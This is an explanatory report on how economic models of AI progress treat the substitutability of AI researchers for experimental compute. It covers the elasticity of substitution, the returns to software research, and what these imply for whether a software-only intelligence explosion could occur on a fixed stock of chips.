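# Can AI researchers substitute for experimental compute? The elasticity assumption in models of automated AI research

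## How models of AI progress represent research done by machines

Economic models of AI progress treat research as a production process that turns cognitive labour and research compute into better software. Cognitive labour is the thinking done by people or AI systems, and research compute is the computing power that laboratories use for experiments. Better software includes training methods, model designs, data and other techniques that get more capability from the same chips. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. No one has yet established its value for AI research, and forecasts of what happens once AI systems do the research depend heavily on it.

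Suppose a laboratory gained a million AI researchers overnight, each as able as a good human one, but no new chips. How much faster would its software improve? It could improve much faster if better judgement about which experiments to run can replace most of the experiments. But if an idea counts for little until someone has tested it at scale, most of the million would be waiting for the same chips. The answer bears on whether there could be a software-only intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

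Real laboratories keep adding chips. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Modellers hold the number of chips fixed to study the software loop by itself. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes that loop from one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots manufacture more of them. The software loop has the shortest delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months, while producing a stock of newly designed chips takes many months and building a chip factory takes years. An intelligence explosion that needed only software improvements could therefore be the most sudden.

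### Three uses of compute

AI companies use compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. The dispute concerns only the compute used for experiments, called research compute here. Experiments show which ideas are worth including in the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. Inference means running a trained model, whether to answer customers or to do research. Inference compute determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run, and those researchers would then have to share the research compute.

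Experiments appear to take a large part of the budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the estimates are 22.6% and 12.3%. The remainder includes generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released, as well as experiments. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do. The OpenAI estimate is also uncertain because Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, which relied on projections for the last quarter of that year.

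Almost no public information exists about the compute used to run AI researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for data on the share of research spending that goes to this compute and found none. They cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been below 1% before it grew, so this use of compute was negligible until very recently.

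### Where the models come from

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Growth economics later gave a reason to doubt this. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that the record of industrialised economies did not fit the theories of the time, in which a larger research effort meant permanently faster growth. He proposed a model in which new ideas become harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more researchers. The long-run growth rate then depends partly on how fast the population grows, because population growth has to supply those researchers in the long run.

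If AI systems did research, discoveries would become a source of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues credit Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) with working out when AI automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. They describe Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023) as an early formal model of the takeoff in AI itself.

### The law of motion

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the Jones model for an AI laboratory as follows:

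dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

The left side of the equation is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves. A can be defined by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so that A doubles when the same result takes half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that A grew by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, based on the compute needed to predict text as accurately as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. F(K, L) is research effort, which depends on research compute K and cognitive labour L. The constant θ only sets the scale.

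The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ. If φ is below 1, the same effort yields a smaller percentage gain each year as A rises. For example, if φ = 0, constant effort adds a constant amount to A each year, so if going from 1 to 2 takes one year, going from 2 to 4 takes two years and going from 4 to 8 takes four. The growth rate would rise without any increase in effort only if φ were above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

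The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. Research teams working at the same time sometimes pursue the same idea, or miss a result that would have saved them work. If λ is 1, there is no such waste and doubling the effort doubles the pace of research, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort.

For many purposes the two exponents matter only in combination, as the returns to software research:

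r = λ / (1 − φ)

The formula follows from the condition for steady growth. The growth rate of A stays constant only if F^λ rises exactly as fast as A^(φ−1) falls, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Software then grows r times as fast as effort. Equivalently, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. When r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient, and when r is 0.5, efficiency doubles only after cumulative effort has quadrupled. In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1.

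Any r estimated from historical data calls for caution, because laboratories were adding chips and researchers at the same time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) draws on estimates that measure effort by the number of human researchers, and these may credit researchers with some progress that came from the growing supply of compute. The Forethought report acknowledges this problem and lowers its best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to allow for constant hardware.

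### Research effort and the elasticity of substitution

That leaves F, the production function, which is what the argument over compute is about. Most of the literature uses a family called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

F(K, L) = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of compute relative to labour. The substitution parameter ρ determines how far one can replace the other, and the elasticity is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Some papers report ρ and others σ, which often causes confusion. A ρ of −0.4, for example, corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7.

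Economists define σ as the percentage change in the cost-minimising ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the rental price of chips, a laboratory with σ = 2 will raise its compute per researcher by 2%, and one with σ = 0.5 will raise it by 0.5%. The definition matters for a million AI researchers because σ also determines how fast an extra unit of labour loses value as labour becomes plentiful. When the ratio of labour to compute doubles, the value of an extra unit of labour, relative to an extra unit of compute, falls by a factor of 2^(1/σ). It halves if σ is 1 and falls to a quarter if σ is 0.5.

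Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 (negative ρ) and substitutes when σ is above 1. At σ = 1 the function is Cobb–Douglas, F = K^γ · L^(1−γ), in which each input has diminishing returns but neither caps output. At σ = 0 it is the Leontief function, in which research needs its inputs in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, so more of one alone adds nothing.

The table below applies the formula to a laboratory that increases its cognitive labour but keeps its research compute fixed. Both inputs start at 1. Their weights are equal, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also assumes.

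| ρ | σ | Research effort after labour doubles | Research effort after labour rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (Leontief) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10.4 |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 1.41 | 31.6 |

Except in the Leontief case, a single doubling of labour produces similar gains in research effort. The gain is 33% if ρ = −1 and 41% if ρ = 0, which would be hard to distinguish by watching a laboratory double its staff, and a modest error in γ would outweigh the difference. With Cobb–Douglas and a weight of 0.7 on compute, the gain is only 23%. The forecasts differ much more in the thousandfold column. A laboratory with a thousand researchers that gained a million more would have roughly a thousandfold increase in labour, and its research effort would double if ρ is −1 and rise about thirtyfold if ρ is 0. The pace of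 software progress would rise by the same factor only if λ is 1, and by less if AI researchers duplicate one another's work.

CES is convenient because its algebra is tractable and it describes substitution with one parameter, σ. But nothing about AI research requires σ to be the same at every mix of inputs, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is not obvious what the true function looks like.

### Closing the loop

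So far nothing in the law of motion is peculiar to AI. With human researchers only, L is a headcount, and it grows when the laboratory hires. Whitfill and Wu then suppose that at some date an AI system appears that can fully replace a human researcher, and write cognitive labour as

L = H + A · K_inf / c

where H is human labour, K_inf is inference compute and c is the compute it takes to run one AI researcher. The important symbol is A. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so A now appears twice in the law of motion, once as past progress that makes new ideas harder to find and once inside F as a source of labour. A tenfold gain in efficiency means ten times as many AI researchers with no new hardware. The formula uses one A for two things that might diverge, the efficiency of training models and the efficiency of running them.

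The initial jump in labour could be very large. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that the chips used for one training run could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, with many millions likely within a few years. However, the size of the jump depends heavily on c. If an AI system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand people.

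The formula includes the number of researchers but not, directly, their ability. Forethought handles this by converting quality into quantity. It counts an improvement in capability as a doubling of software if the improvement raises the AI systems' cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This conversion assumes that a smarter researcher is equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, even when both are limited to the same chips.

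The same report illustrates the loop with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and later ones keep getting shorter. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. The value of r is about 1.7 in the first case and about 0.6 in the second.

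This toy model does not include experiments. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month however many others share the hardware, which amounts to setting F equal to L. If a fixed amount of research compute is added and combined with labour using Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, two AI researchers together write 1.4 papers a month and four write two. The doublings in the accelerating case then take 2, 2.1 and 2.25 months, or 2, 2.25 and 2.8 months with ρ = −1. The difficulty of finding new ideas is the same in all these runs, so the explosion becomes a slowdown only because of how labour and compute combine.

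## How the forecast changes with the elasticity

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much a larger workforce increases research effort, which depends on the elasticity σ and on compute's weight γ.

### The long-run conditions

Whitfill and Wu work out how the growth rate of A changes as A becomes very large while chips and human staff stay the same. To do this, they find the total power of A on the right-hand side of the law of motion. If the equation reduces to dA/dt = C · A^m, where C is a constant, the growth rate is C · A^(m−1). When m is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is an intelligence explosion in their sense.

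The power m is φ plus whatever A adds through the number of AI researchers in F, and the elasticity determines how large that addition is:

| Elasticity | Research effort when AI labour is abundant | Condition for an explosion | Same condition in terms of r, for φ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | Approaches a constant | φ > 1 | No r is high enough |
| σ = 1 | Proportional to A^(1−γ) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | r > 1/(1−γ) |
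| σ above 1 | Proportional to A | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |

The middle row comes from substituting L, which is proportional to A, into K^γ · L^(1−γ) and raising the result to the power λ. When σ is above 1, the labour term in the CES formula outgrows the compute term until compute hardly matters, so research effort rises in proportion to the number of researchers. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F approaches γ^(1/ρ) · K, which does not depend on A.

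When σ is below 1, the condition for an explosion is very demanding. Adding AI researchers eventually stops increasing research effort, so an explosion would require constant effort to produce ever faster growth. In that case, a constant human staff on constant chips could cause an explosion too. For example, if φ = 1.5 and software efficiency is now tripling each year, a laboratory that never hired anyone or bought another chip would reach infinite efficiency in about 1.8 years.

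The historical record gives some reason to doubt that φ is so high. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume that software efficiency has grown at a constant rate while laboratories added both staff and chips. If φ were 1 or more, that growth should have accelerated. But they regard the evidence for a constant rate as weak, and suggest that reasoning models may have marked an acceleration. Like Whitfill and Wu, they conclude that if the inputs are complements, so that research effort can keep growing only if both inputs grow, fixed compute rules out an explosion whatever the value of r.

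With Cobb–Douglas, the required r depends on compute's weight. It is 2 if labour and compute have equal weights, 3 if compute's weight is two-thirds, and about 1.4 if it is 0.3. The toy model's accelerating case had an r of about 1.7, which is below 2, so it became a slowdown once the model included experimental compute with the same weight as labour.

All of these conditions assume that better algorithms multiply researchers but not experiments, which Forethought disputes. The conditions also change abruptly at σ = 1. With φ below 1, an elasticity of 0.99 rules out an explosion, as does an elasticity of zero, but the two would look very different in practice. With equal weights and σ = 0.99, research effort could grow by a factor of about 10^30 before reaching its limit. No laboratory will get that far, and Forethought expects r to fall to zero anyway as software approaches the physical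 limits of what a fixed stock of chips can do. The condition for acceleration at a given moment is therefore more useful for forecasting.

### When acceleration stops

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes acceleration at a given level of technology from acceleration that continues indefinitely. Its model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, but the distinction also applies to the law of motion used here.

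Let s be labour's share of marginal research output, meaning the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%. Compute's share is defined in the same way, and the two shares add up to 1 because doubling both inputs doubles research effort.

Suppose AI systems do nearly all the research and software efficiency improves by 1%. New ideas become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by (1 − φ)%. But the same chips can now run 1% more AI researchers, which raises research effort by s% and the growth rate by λ · s%. Progress accelerates if λ · s is greater than 1 − φ. Dividing by λ gives

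s > 1/r

With compute fixed at 1, the CES formula implies

s = (1 − γ) · L^ρ / [γ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]

With Cobb–Douglas, s always equals 1 − γ, so the test has the same result at every level of labour. If ρ is negative, s falls towards zero as labour grows. Progress can then accelerate at first and later slow down, even with r and σ unchanged.

Acceleration may also take time to begin. While people still do much of the research, a 1% gain in efficiency adds less than 1% to total labour, because it increases only the AI part. Acceleration then requires s multiplied by the AI fraction of total labour to exceed 1/r. An acceleration can start as AI systems take over the work and that fraction rises, and it can end later as s falls.

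The following example is arithmetic, not an estimate. It assumes that labour and compute have equal weights, compute stays at 1, labour starts at 1 and consists entirely of AI systems, and r is 3. Labour's share starts at one half, and progress accelerates until that share falls to one third. The share reaches one third when L^ρ equals one half, by which point labour has grown by a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). The last column also assumes that λ is 1.

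| ρ | Growth in labour when acceleration stops | Research effort at that point, relative to the start | Growth rate of software at that point, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 5.7-fold | 2.1 | 1.15 |
| −0.2 | 32-fold | 4.2 | 1.33 |
| −0.1 | 1,024-fold | 17.8 | 1.76 |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | Never stops | n/a | n/a |

Because the number of chips is fixed, labour grows by the same factor as software efficiency. At ρ = −0.2, for example, the software becomes 32 times as efficient before progress starts to slow.

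The acceleration is surprisingly mild at ρ = −0.1. The growth rate keeps rising through a thousandfold improvement in software but never reaches twice its starting value. By the same point, it would have risen 3.2-fold with Cobb–Douglas and about a hundredfold if research needed no compute. Labour's share starts only slightly above the one third required for growth to accelerate, so most of the gain from extra researchers goes into offsetting the growing difficulty of research.

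If r is 1.5 instead, labour's share has to exceed two thirds for progress to accelerate. It starts at one half, so progress slows from the beginning at every negative ρ. Progress also slows under Cobb–Douglas, which keeps the share at one half. In that case, the growth rate falls by about 11% each time software efficiency doubles, if λ is 1. Lowering the weight on compute to 0.25 would raise labour's share under Cobb–Douglas to three quarters, and progress would accelerate without end.

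When σ is above 1, labour's share rises as labour grows, so the slowdown comes before the acceleration. With σ = 2, equal weights and r = 1.5, progress slows until labour has quadrupled and accelerates from then on. A slow start would therefore not rule out an explosion if the inputs were substitutes.

The test may also explain a disputed claim. Epoch AI argued that an elasticity of 0.7, taken from US manufacturing, would be enough to make a software-only explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought was unsure where the claim came from and tried to reconstruct it from the maximum speed of research. The claim may instead refer to the point at which acceleration stops. At ρ = −0.4, with equal weights, acceleration stops before efficiency has improved tenfold for any r below about 3.5. If this is what Epoch AI meant, the claim is correct, but software would continue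 to improve after that point.

### The ceiling on research effort

With compute fixed at 1 and ρ below zero, research effort cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ), however much labour the laboratory has. Forethought writes α for compute's weight and treats research effort as the pace of software progress, so the same formula gives its maximum speed. The maximum speed is the multiple of today's pace that unlimited cognitive labour could reach with compute fixed. It equals the ceiling on effort only if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, the maximum speed is the square root of the ceiling, so a ceiling of 32 limits progress to 5.7 times today's pace.

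| ρ | σ | Ceiling if compute's weight is 0.3 | Ceiling if it is 0.5 | Ceiling if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 11 | 4 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 20 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 412 | 32 | 5.9 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | about 169,000 | 1,024 | 35 |
| 0 | 1 | None | None | None |

With equal weights, the ceilings happen to be the same numbers as the stopping points in the example with r = 3, but the ceilings are multiples of research effort and the stopping points were multiples of labour. At ρ = −0.2, acceleration stops when effort has risen only about fourfold, far below its ceiling of 32.

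Compute's weight can matter as much as the elasticity, though Forethought considers it less important than ρ for its purposes. At ρ = −0.2, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 412 to about 6, which is close to the ceiling for ρ = −0.4 with equal weights. Reporting only ρ or σ is therefore not enough to determine the maximum speed.

If both inputs equal 1 today, the weight γ is the percentage by which research effort would rise if the laboratory had 1% more compute. A laboratory that already has plenty of researchers for its chips would have a high γ and would gain little from a million more researchers.

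γ can be estimated from spending, because in competitive markets a laboratory that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's share of marginal output. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for between 59% and 75% of research spending, with a central value of 67%. If γ is two-thirds, the ceiling falls to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, 7.6 at −0.2 and 58 at −0.1, all much lower than the figures for equal weights. The reliability of these results depends on the assumption of competitive markets and the guess about spending.

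The elasticity also affects how soon the ceiling matters. With equal weights, research effort reaches half its ceiling after labour has grown 17-fold at ρ = −0.4 and nearly 14,000-fold at ρ = −0.2. This is why Forethought, which thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, expects compute to matter little at first and a great deal later. After a hundredfold increase in labour, research effort is 6 times its starting level at ρ = −0.2 and 10 times at ρ = 0. After a 100,000-fold increase, it is 20 times its starting level at ρ = −0.2 and 316 times at ρ = 0.

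That is a reasonable description of the level of research effort, but acceleration is more sensitive to ρ. In the example with r = 3, acceleration stops after a 32-fold increase in labour at ρ = −0.2 and never stops at ρ = 0. Limited compute can therefore stop progress from accelerating well before it greatly reduces how much research gets done.

### Published estimates of the returns to research

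Whether these stopping points are realistic depends on r, which researchers usually estimate by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Tadepalli compares his own estimate with earlier ones, including those of Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Davidson and Houlden (2025). The last column below adds 1/r, the labour share needed for progress to accelerate at each central value.

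| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range | Labour share required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Over 100% |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 93% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 83% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 79% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% |
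| Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1–4 | 100% down to 25% |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are statistical intervals and Forethought's is a best guess. Forethought based its guess partly on earlier Epoch AI results, which gave central values of 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for logical satisfiability solvers. It considers the last three less relevant to frontier AI. It then allowed for capability gains that efficiency measures miss and for improvements made after the main training run, each of which might raise r by up to a factor of two.

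If r is below 1, as in the chess estimate, progress slows at any elasticity, because even a labour share of 100% would not be enough. If r is between 1 and 2, as in the central estimates for computer vision and language models, an explosion requires either σ above 1 or a weight on compute of less than one half. The language-model estimate of 1.89 is just below 2, the Cobb–Douglas threshold with equal weights. If r is above 2, Cobb–Douglas with equal weights gives an explosion, while σ slightly below 1 gives an acceleration that eventually stops. If compute's weight is two-thirds, the threshold rises to 3. Ho and Whitfill make this adjustment by dividing their estimates by three, which puts all the central values below 1.

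However, such adjustments can count the same problem twice. Forethought's lower range for constant hardware, 0.5–2, is half its original range, which is the reduction that Cobb–Douglas with equal weights would imply. Anyone who uses the lower range should therefore compare it with 1, because comparing it with 2 would adjust for the constant hardware a second time.

Ho and Whitfill also tried to avoid the problem by including compute among the inputs. They put the annual growth of OpenAI's compute spending since late 2022 at about 1.3 in natural logarithms, the growth of its staff at 0.85 and the growth of software efficiency at 1.1. Weighting compute by two-thirds and staff by one-third gives input growth of 1.15, so r is about 0.96. At that value, progress with fixed compute would slow even if σ were above 1. But a software growth rate only 5% higher would bring r to 1.

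The inputs are hard to measure, and the errors do not all bias the estimates in the same direction. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates use the number of published papers in a field to represent research effort. This omits ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe much to computer vision research. Their company data also omit academic research. Including it would probably raise r, because academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies.

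Other evidence could lower estimates of r when compute is fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a few innovations that help more at larger training scales. Those gains might slow if compute stopped growing. But the article also describes some earlier analyses of a software explosion as too conservative, so it does not support lowering estimates of r in general.

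Tadepalli draws the inputs to his model at random from plausible ranges and finds an explosion in 49% of cases. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in whether one occurs, and uncertainty about his elasticity for only 2%. The 2% figure does not measure the importance of σ, the elasticity between labour and experiments, because his elasticity describes substitution between research tasks, and between human and AI labour on those tasks.

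### Explosion, distance and speed

Much of the literature uses "intelligence explosion" for three separate questions: whether progress explodes in the limit, how far it goes before slowing, and how fast it becomes. Whitfill and Wu define the term by what happens in the limit. Forethought's report on compute bottlenecks defines it by how far and how fast progress goes, as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute is the amount of computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so with fixed hardware the whole increase has to come from better algorithms.

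An explosion in Forethought's sense is possible with σ below 1, but only if the maximum speed of progress is high enough. If software efficiency now triples each year, gaining five orders of magnitude in a year requires progress more than ten times as fast. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, the maximum speed is only 5.7 times today's, which would yield less than three orders of magnitude in a year even if ideas did not become harder to find. At ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 32 times today's speed, which would allow five orders of magnitude, although diminishing returns could still prevent it.

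A large initial jump in labour can make progress much faster even if progress then slows. Suppose AI systems suddenly increase a laboratory's cognitive labour a thousandfold, with ρ = −0.2, equal weights, r = 3 and λ = 1. Research effort immediately rises about tenfold, but labour's share of marginal output falls to 20%, well below the third needed to keep progress from slowing. Progress therefore slows from the first day. Even so, starting from today's pace of one tripling per year, software efficiency would improve tenfold in about three months, a hundredfold in seven or eight months and a thousandfold in about 15 months. At today's pace, a thousandfold improvement would take more than six years.

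In this example, several years of progress happen in little more than one year, even though progress doesn't accelerate after the jump or explode in the limit. The failure of the long-run condition is therefore weak evidence about whether governments would have time to respond.

If r is 1 instead, the same jump produces the first tenfold improvement in about seven months, but a hundredfold improvement takes about five years, longer than it would at one tripling per year. The initial increase in speed is the same in both cases because it depends only on the size of the jump, the elasticity, the weight and λ, but r affects how long the benefit lasts.

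Progress continues after research effort reaches its ceiling. With constant effort and φ below 1, software efficiency eventually grows as a power of time, with an exponent of r/λ. If r is 3 and λ is 1, it grows roughly with the cube of time. The growth rate keeps falling, but the equation puts no upper limit on efficiency. A maximum speed of six or thirty limits the pace of progress, while how far software can improve on fixed chips depends on physical limits that the model leaves out.

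Forethought makes a similar point about slowing progress, though it doesn't model experiments separately. If software efficiency first doubles in one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the four doublings after the first take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

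These calculations probably overstate how quickly a sudden influx of labour could take effect. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Jones model puts no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so a large enough workforce can produce almost instant progress. But experiments take time, and some discoveries have to come before others. They describe an alternative, proposed by the economist Phil Trammell, in which research input and existing software quality are complements, so a sudden increase in research would have a limited effect until the software improved. This would add another elasticity to the model and, they note, make it harder to estimate.

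## The view that fixed compute soon stops the acceleration

Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a machine learning model will help, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. Forethought describes how a sceptic would argue from this fact, though it doesn't accept the argument. Better researchers can get more from each experiment, for example by designing it well or stopping it early, but eventually they have no waste left to remove. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed number of chips, researchers then can't run experiments any faster, so progress slows.

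This argument still allows a burst of progress at the start. Suppose software efficiency now doubles every seven and a half months, and a million AI researchers could make research compute at most ten times as productive. The next doubling would take about three weeks. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many experiments as the one before, the first six take about 16 months and make software 64 times as efficient, compared with about four times at today's pace. The seventh takes more than eight months, which is longer than a doubling takes today.

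The example assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), which presents research by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, warns that a model with researchers as the only input would overstate the case for an explosion if software progress did little to reduce this compute. Sceptics can defend the assumption by arguing that only near-frontier experiments show whether an idea works, and that these experiments grow along with the largest training runs.

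The same article has some direct evidence that advances take more and more experiments. It estimates r for the chess program Stockfish at 0.83, measuring research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, not the number of developers. At that value, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about 16 times as many tests in total. Epoch AI trusted this estimate more than its others because the data were much better, though chess programs are very different from language models.

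### Epoch AI's estimate of how far an explosion would go

Epoch AI's researchers had concluded that a software-only explosion was about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett call that assumption "most likely incorrect". They think it more plausible that research needs both cognitive effort and experimental data, which are complements to some degree. Any acceleration would then last only until a laboratory ran short of compute and had to wait for more chips.

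How soon fixed compute would stop the acceleration depends on the elasticity, and Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research. They therefore used 0.7, Oberfield and Raval's estimate for labour and capital in manufacturing, to argue that an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

The article doesn't include the calculation behind its tenfold figure. Forethought's reconstruction relies on a limit on how fast software improves, not how far, so it can't produce the figure without further assumptions. The point at which acceleration stops does fit the figure if r is below about 3.5.

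The claim can also hold under a stricter definition, in which the explosion ends only when progress has slowed to today's pace. Suppose AI systems increase a laboratory's labour a thousandfold, with ρ = −0.4, equal weights and λ = 1. Research effort immediately rises about fivefold. If r is 1 and software efficiency currently triples each year, efficiency improves about fivefold in nine months, and by then progress is back to today's pace. The gain before that point is less than tenfold for any r up to about 1.4. The central estimates of r for chess and computer vision are within that range, but at the language-model estimate of 1.89 the gain is about 24-fold.

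Epoch AI's claim is easier to defend if compute has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assume. The gain is then less than tenfold for any r up to about 2.3, a range that includes the language-model estimate. The claim is therefore reasonable if the elasticity is about 0.7. Erdil and Barnett were much less sure of that value. They described their evidence as low in quality and accepted that the elasticity in AI research might be 1 or higher, but thought that experience elsewhere in the economy should make an explosion unlikely by default.

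### Software progress while compute was growing

The sceptics have some historical support, because AI has never had a long period of rapid software progress on a fixed stock of chips. Among the software fields that Epoch AI compared, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI suggested in its 2024 article that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, some of which are more efficient.

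The match between the two growth rates is weak evidence about σ, however. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's staff also more than doubled each year after late 2022, so hiring could explain some of the progress. Rapid software progress may also have attracted investment in chips. Even if compute caused much of the progress, Cobb–Douglas would fit the record as well as a lower elasticity, because the two differ mainly when one input grows far more than the other. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that we can't tell from the coincidence how strongly experiments and researchers complement each other.

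They also point out that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment had already automated parts of research without any dramatic acceleration. This suggests that research tasks are complements to one another, but it doesn't show whether thinking can replace experiments. The observation has also become harder to rely on since 2025. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a report on Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of an acceleration there that began in late 2025, and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But much of the data is private, and because Anthropic keeps adding chips, its acceleration doesn't show what would happen if it stopped adding them.

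### Gains that appear only at scale

More detailed evidence comes from studies of which innovations made language models more efficient. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They began with a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, including the switch to Transformers from an older type of network called an LSTM. Multiplying the individual savings would give 21.7. Adding published estimates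 for innovations they didn't test, such as better datasets, brought the total to less than 100.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. But a version of the Transformer that lacked four improvements made since 2017 gained from extra compute at almost the same rate as the modern version, so those improvements seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

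At the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 calculations, the extrapolated advantage of an early Transformer over an LSTM is 352-fold. The other gain that depends on scale came from a better balance between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that data grow more slowly than model size, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. Innovations that help equally at every scale contribute another factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the doublings in that total.

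The exact numbers are uncertain because the fitted curves start at 10^16 calculations, about a million times below the compute budgets to which the paper extends them, and because more tuning might have made the LSTM scale better. But the two changes would still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope were 25% larger or smaller than measured.

If the finding is right, some apparent software progress is really growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that trains ever larger models with the same modern algorithm. Its algorithmic efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a standard Transformer. The apparent progress would end as soon as the laboratory's training runs stopped growing. Estimates of r based on historical growth rates that include such gains would therefore be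 too high for a laboratory with fixed compute.

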